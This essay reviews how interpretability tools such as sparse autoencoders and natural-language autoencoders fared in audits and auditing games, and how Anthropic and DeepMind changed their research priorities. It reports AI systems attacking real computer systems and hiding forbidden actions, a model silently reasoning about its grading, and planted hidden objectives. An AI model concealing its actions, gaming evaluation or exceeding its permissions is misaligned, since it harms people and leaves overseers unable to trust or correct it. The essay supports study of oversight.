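Anthropic kept using interpretability to check models before release, but relied increasingly on tools whose output people can read directly. After the steering work on Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers used NLAs in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where the NLAs helped explain the model's unexpected replies in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also describe the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, in which NLAs suggested that the model was thinking, without saying so, about how its work would be graded.

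They want an alternative to SAEs mainly because an SAE's dictionary may have gaps in unpredictable places and because someone has to work out what each feature means. Activation oracles avoid the second problem, but they may be less reliable on unfamiliar subjects because they need training questions with known answers. These arguments are based on how the methods work, but the auditing game later gave some support to the concern about gaps, since the SAE had no feature for the idea that connected the model's habits.

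Anthropic's October 2026 update describes another tool of this kind. The J-lens reads out words for the concepts a model represents in its middle layers, and the improved J++ lens more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning. In June, members of Anthropic's fellowship programme were still developing a new version of SAEs, and they described SAEs as a valuable tool.

Several people worked on both the favourable and the unfavourable tests. Marks and Kantamneni, for example, helped develop NLAs and then co-wrote the CHIVE study, in which NLAs gave no uplift. Researchers who publish results against their own tools are probably not choosing tests to make those tools look good. But this overlap also means that much of the evidence comes from a small group, many of them at one company, who may share assumptions about which tasks matter.

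### The argument about ground truth

When NLAs appeared in May 2026, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, complained that nobody had a ground truth to check them against. The reply was that model organisms provide one, because their makers know what they built into them. Anthropic accepts Habryka's premise that researchers can't directly check whether an NLA's description is accurate.

Model organisms address part of the complaint. Investigators with an NLA found the hidden objective more often, which is good evidence that the NLA's text helps. Their success isn't evidence that any particular sentence is true, because a description that is wrong in most of its details can still give an investigator a useful hint. Researchers also know the right answer only for what they planted. They know that they taught the model about reward-model biases, but not what the model represents when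 it adds chocolate to a recipe.

Arithmetic problems also have known answers. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried a quick test with sums that a model has to do in a single pass, without writing down any steps. A tester can work out the right answer and the likely intermediate results, then look for them in the NLA's text. If they are missing, the NLA hasn't necessarily failed, because the model may have used a different method or the information may be in another layer. A test on sums also shows little about whether an NLA can describe a motive.

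Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a check that doesn't require a known answer. They gave Opus 4.6 the couplet's first line, which ends in "grab it", and the NLA's description of the line break mentioned a rabbit. They then edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout, "habit" with "house", and "carrots" with "cheese". They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations and steered the model with the difference. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as its rhyme, and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house".

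The steering worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd lines, such as one about a mouse in a house of a cat. Still, it is evidence that the description's mention of rabbits corresponds to something that affects the model's output. The description also included a quoted line about painting in a white jacket in the summer, which has no obvious connection with the poem. The experiment didn't test that line, so an auditor would still have to decide which parts of a description to believe.

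CHIVE, which came three months later, did not need a planted behaviour to have known answers, because researchers could measure what happened when they changed a prompt. NLAs did not help on those questions. So the reply to Habryka was correct that researchers can test NLAs against known facts, but the results differ greatly between a planted objective and ordinary behaviour.

### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

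Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team had changed over the previous year. The team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into interpretable parts and explaining how the parts work together. It now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is concentrating on detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also does more basic research on how models think and generalise.

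This resembles DeepMind's change a year earlier, but Lindsey gives different reasons. One is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Another is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so companies increasingly need to explain what went wrong.

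These are reasons to want better white-box tools, but they don't show that the existing tools are good enough. A company might reasonably work harder on reading activations, even after disappointing results, if it can no longer trust what its models write.

Lindsey also says that a natural question for interpretability is which features of a situation led a model to act as it did. CHIVE addressed nearly the same question in August, and none of the three tools improved on reading the transcript. This null result evidently did not persuade Lindsey's team to give up this use of interpretability. The team may be right to continue, because the incidents involve more complicated behaviour than most of CHIVE's cases. Researchers could test whether the tools work better on serious incidents.

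The two companies' teams also differ over how much to rely on tests during research. Nanda and colleagues want a proxy task to guide most projects. They say Lindsey prefers to explore a behaviour freely with many tools and use an objective task mainly to check the result at the end. They think Lindsey's team is unusually good at this, but doubt that most other researchers should work the same way.

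### Staff, contracts and new optimism

Shifts of staff and money are weaker evidence about interpretability than they may seem. In November 2026, Anthropic said it was moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Amodei said the company was raising its safety and security standards before training its next models (Mathur, 2026, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*). A company could make such a move because of good or bad interpretability results, or for unrelated reasons.

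OpenAI's choices are also hard to interpret. *How we measure alignment* describes three approaches that the company invests in: fixed tests for known problems, observation of models in training and use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. All three mainly examine what models do, but OpenAI has not attributed this to the failures of white-box tools. On 16 November, it signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Goodfire, will place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI to study its models' internals. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire will mainly monitor and debug training runs.

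A month earlier, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata (2026), had caused a burst of optimism. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, the idea that first led them to use SAEs. In one well-known image model, hardly any neurons in the last layer seemed to have a clear meaning. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the model's architecture and to weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change to the model's size or training data, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In a preliminary study of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of what the essay calls "neuron poles" have one main job.

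Mowshowitz collected reactions to the essay in *I Can See Everything* (2026). Some OpenAI staff who do not work on interpretability thought it might mark a major moment in the history of science, while several interpretability researchers were much less enthusiastic. Mowshowitz called it an important update but not a sign that interpretability would soon be solved. Mowshowitz also warned against comparing the 90% with a much lower earlier figure, because the two measurements are not equivalent.

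Cammarata's evidence came from studying neurons directly, not from an auditing game or a comparison with a baseline. The conclusion may be correct, and it would give defenders a new explanation for the failures of SAEs, that they were untangling something that was never badly tangled. But it doesn't yet show that neurons will be more useful than SAE features. Researchers could test this by giving descriptions of neurons to AuditBench's investigator and comparing its success with that of an investigator that can only chat.

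### Few published probabilities

Casper's forecasts in 2024 remain the best example of numbers published before a result, and they concerned the contents of one paper. Later examples are weaker. One reader said in an online discussion that the AuditBench result was in the bottom tenth of their expectations for white-box tools, but gave this figure only after the result came out. They were surprised that training the models to resist prompts had hurt the white-box tools as much as the black-box ones. Another reader agreed that this was bad news, but thought it counted mainly against current tools, since researchers had explored only a small part of what might be possible.

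The LessWrong page for *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* displays a prediction market's 45% probability that the post will rank among the site's top fifty of 2025. This is a forecast of the post's popularity, not of whether its approach will work.

Anthropic also aims to "reliably detect most model problems" with interpretability by 2027, according to a quotation in Longterm Wiki. A company can aim for something it thinks unlikely, so this target isn't a forecast. It would also be hard to judge without a list of problems, a required detection rate and a black-box method for comparison.

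We can't tell how far a result changed people's beliefs without knowing what probabilities they held before it. A change of plan is a poor substitute because it also depends on what else the team could do. Suppose a team gives SAE research a 30% chance of success and another project 28%, with the same costs and benefits. A negative result that lowers the first figure to 25% would make the team switch. A team that began at 60% would fall only to about 54% on the same evidence, so it would continue. Someone who saw only their plans might think the second team had ignored the result, although both teams gave it the same weight.

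The gap also makes it impossible to check who was right. If Nanda and Marks had each published a probability that SAEs would give uplift in a new auditing game, readers could now compare the two. Terms like "less excited" and "promising" can describe very different probabilities, and people can reinterpret them after seeing a result.

### Other causes of the changes

The most obvious rival explanation for DeepMind's move away from improving SAEs is that ordinary probes worked well. Smith and colleagues were surprised both by how poorly the SAE probes did and by how well the ordinary ones did. If the ordinary probes had also done badly, the team might have kept trying to improve SAEs for lack of anything better. The effects of the two findings are hard to separate, though both came from the same test.

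Researchers were disappointed with SAEs for other reasons too. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) attributes the pessimism of 2024 and 2025 partly to SAEs doing worse than simpler methods, but also mentions that different teams got different features from the same model and that features were much vaguer than they had seemed. For example, a feature that researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any text that expressed awe. These problems could have made researchers lose faith in SAEs even without a comparison to any baseline.

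Improvements in auditing models through conversation explain only some of the changes. They are consistent with DeepMind's study of Gemini, where reading the model's reasoning was enough. At Anthropic, however, Lindsey now cites the declining reliability of reading a model's reasoning as a reason to do more white-box work. If better black-box tools were the main cause, Anthropic's team should have moved away from studying activations, but it has moved toward it.

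Rapid progress in AI probably influenced both teams. Nanda and colleagues give two broad causes for their change: this progress and their experience with interpretability. They say that the strongest argument for the new approach is now the good it seems likely to do. Lindsey's shorter time horizon and emphasis on recent incidents suggest that AI progress influenced the other team too. Either team might have turned to more immediate problems even if SAEs had done fairly well.

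The evidence that test results influenced research plans is therefore strongest for DeepMind's decision in March 2025. The team cited specific results, acted soon after them, and cut back the research most directly related to them, while keeping SAEs for exploratory work. Its broader change in December had more causes. At Anthropic, the connection is much weaker, because the team's stated reasons concern what its models now do more than how its tools performed.
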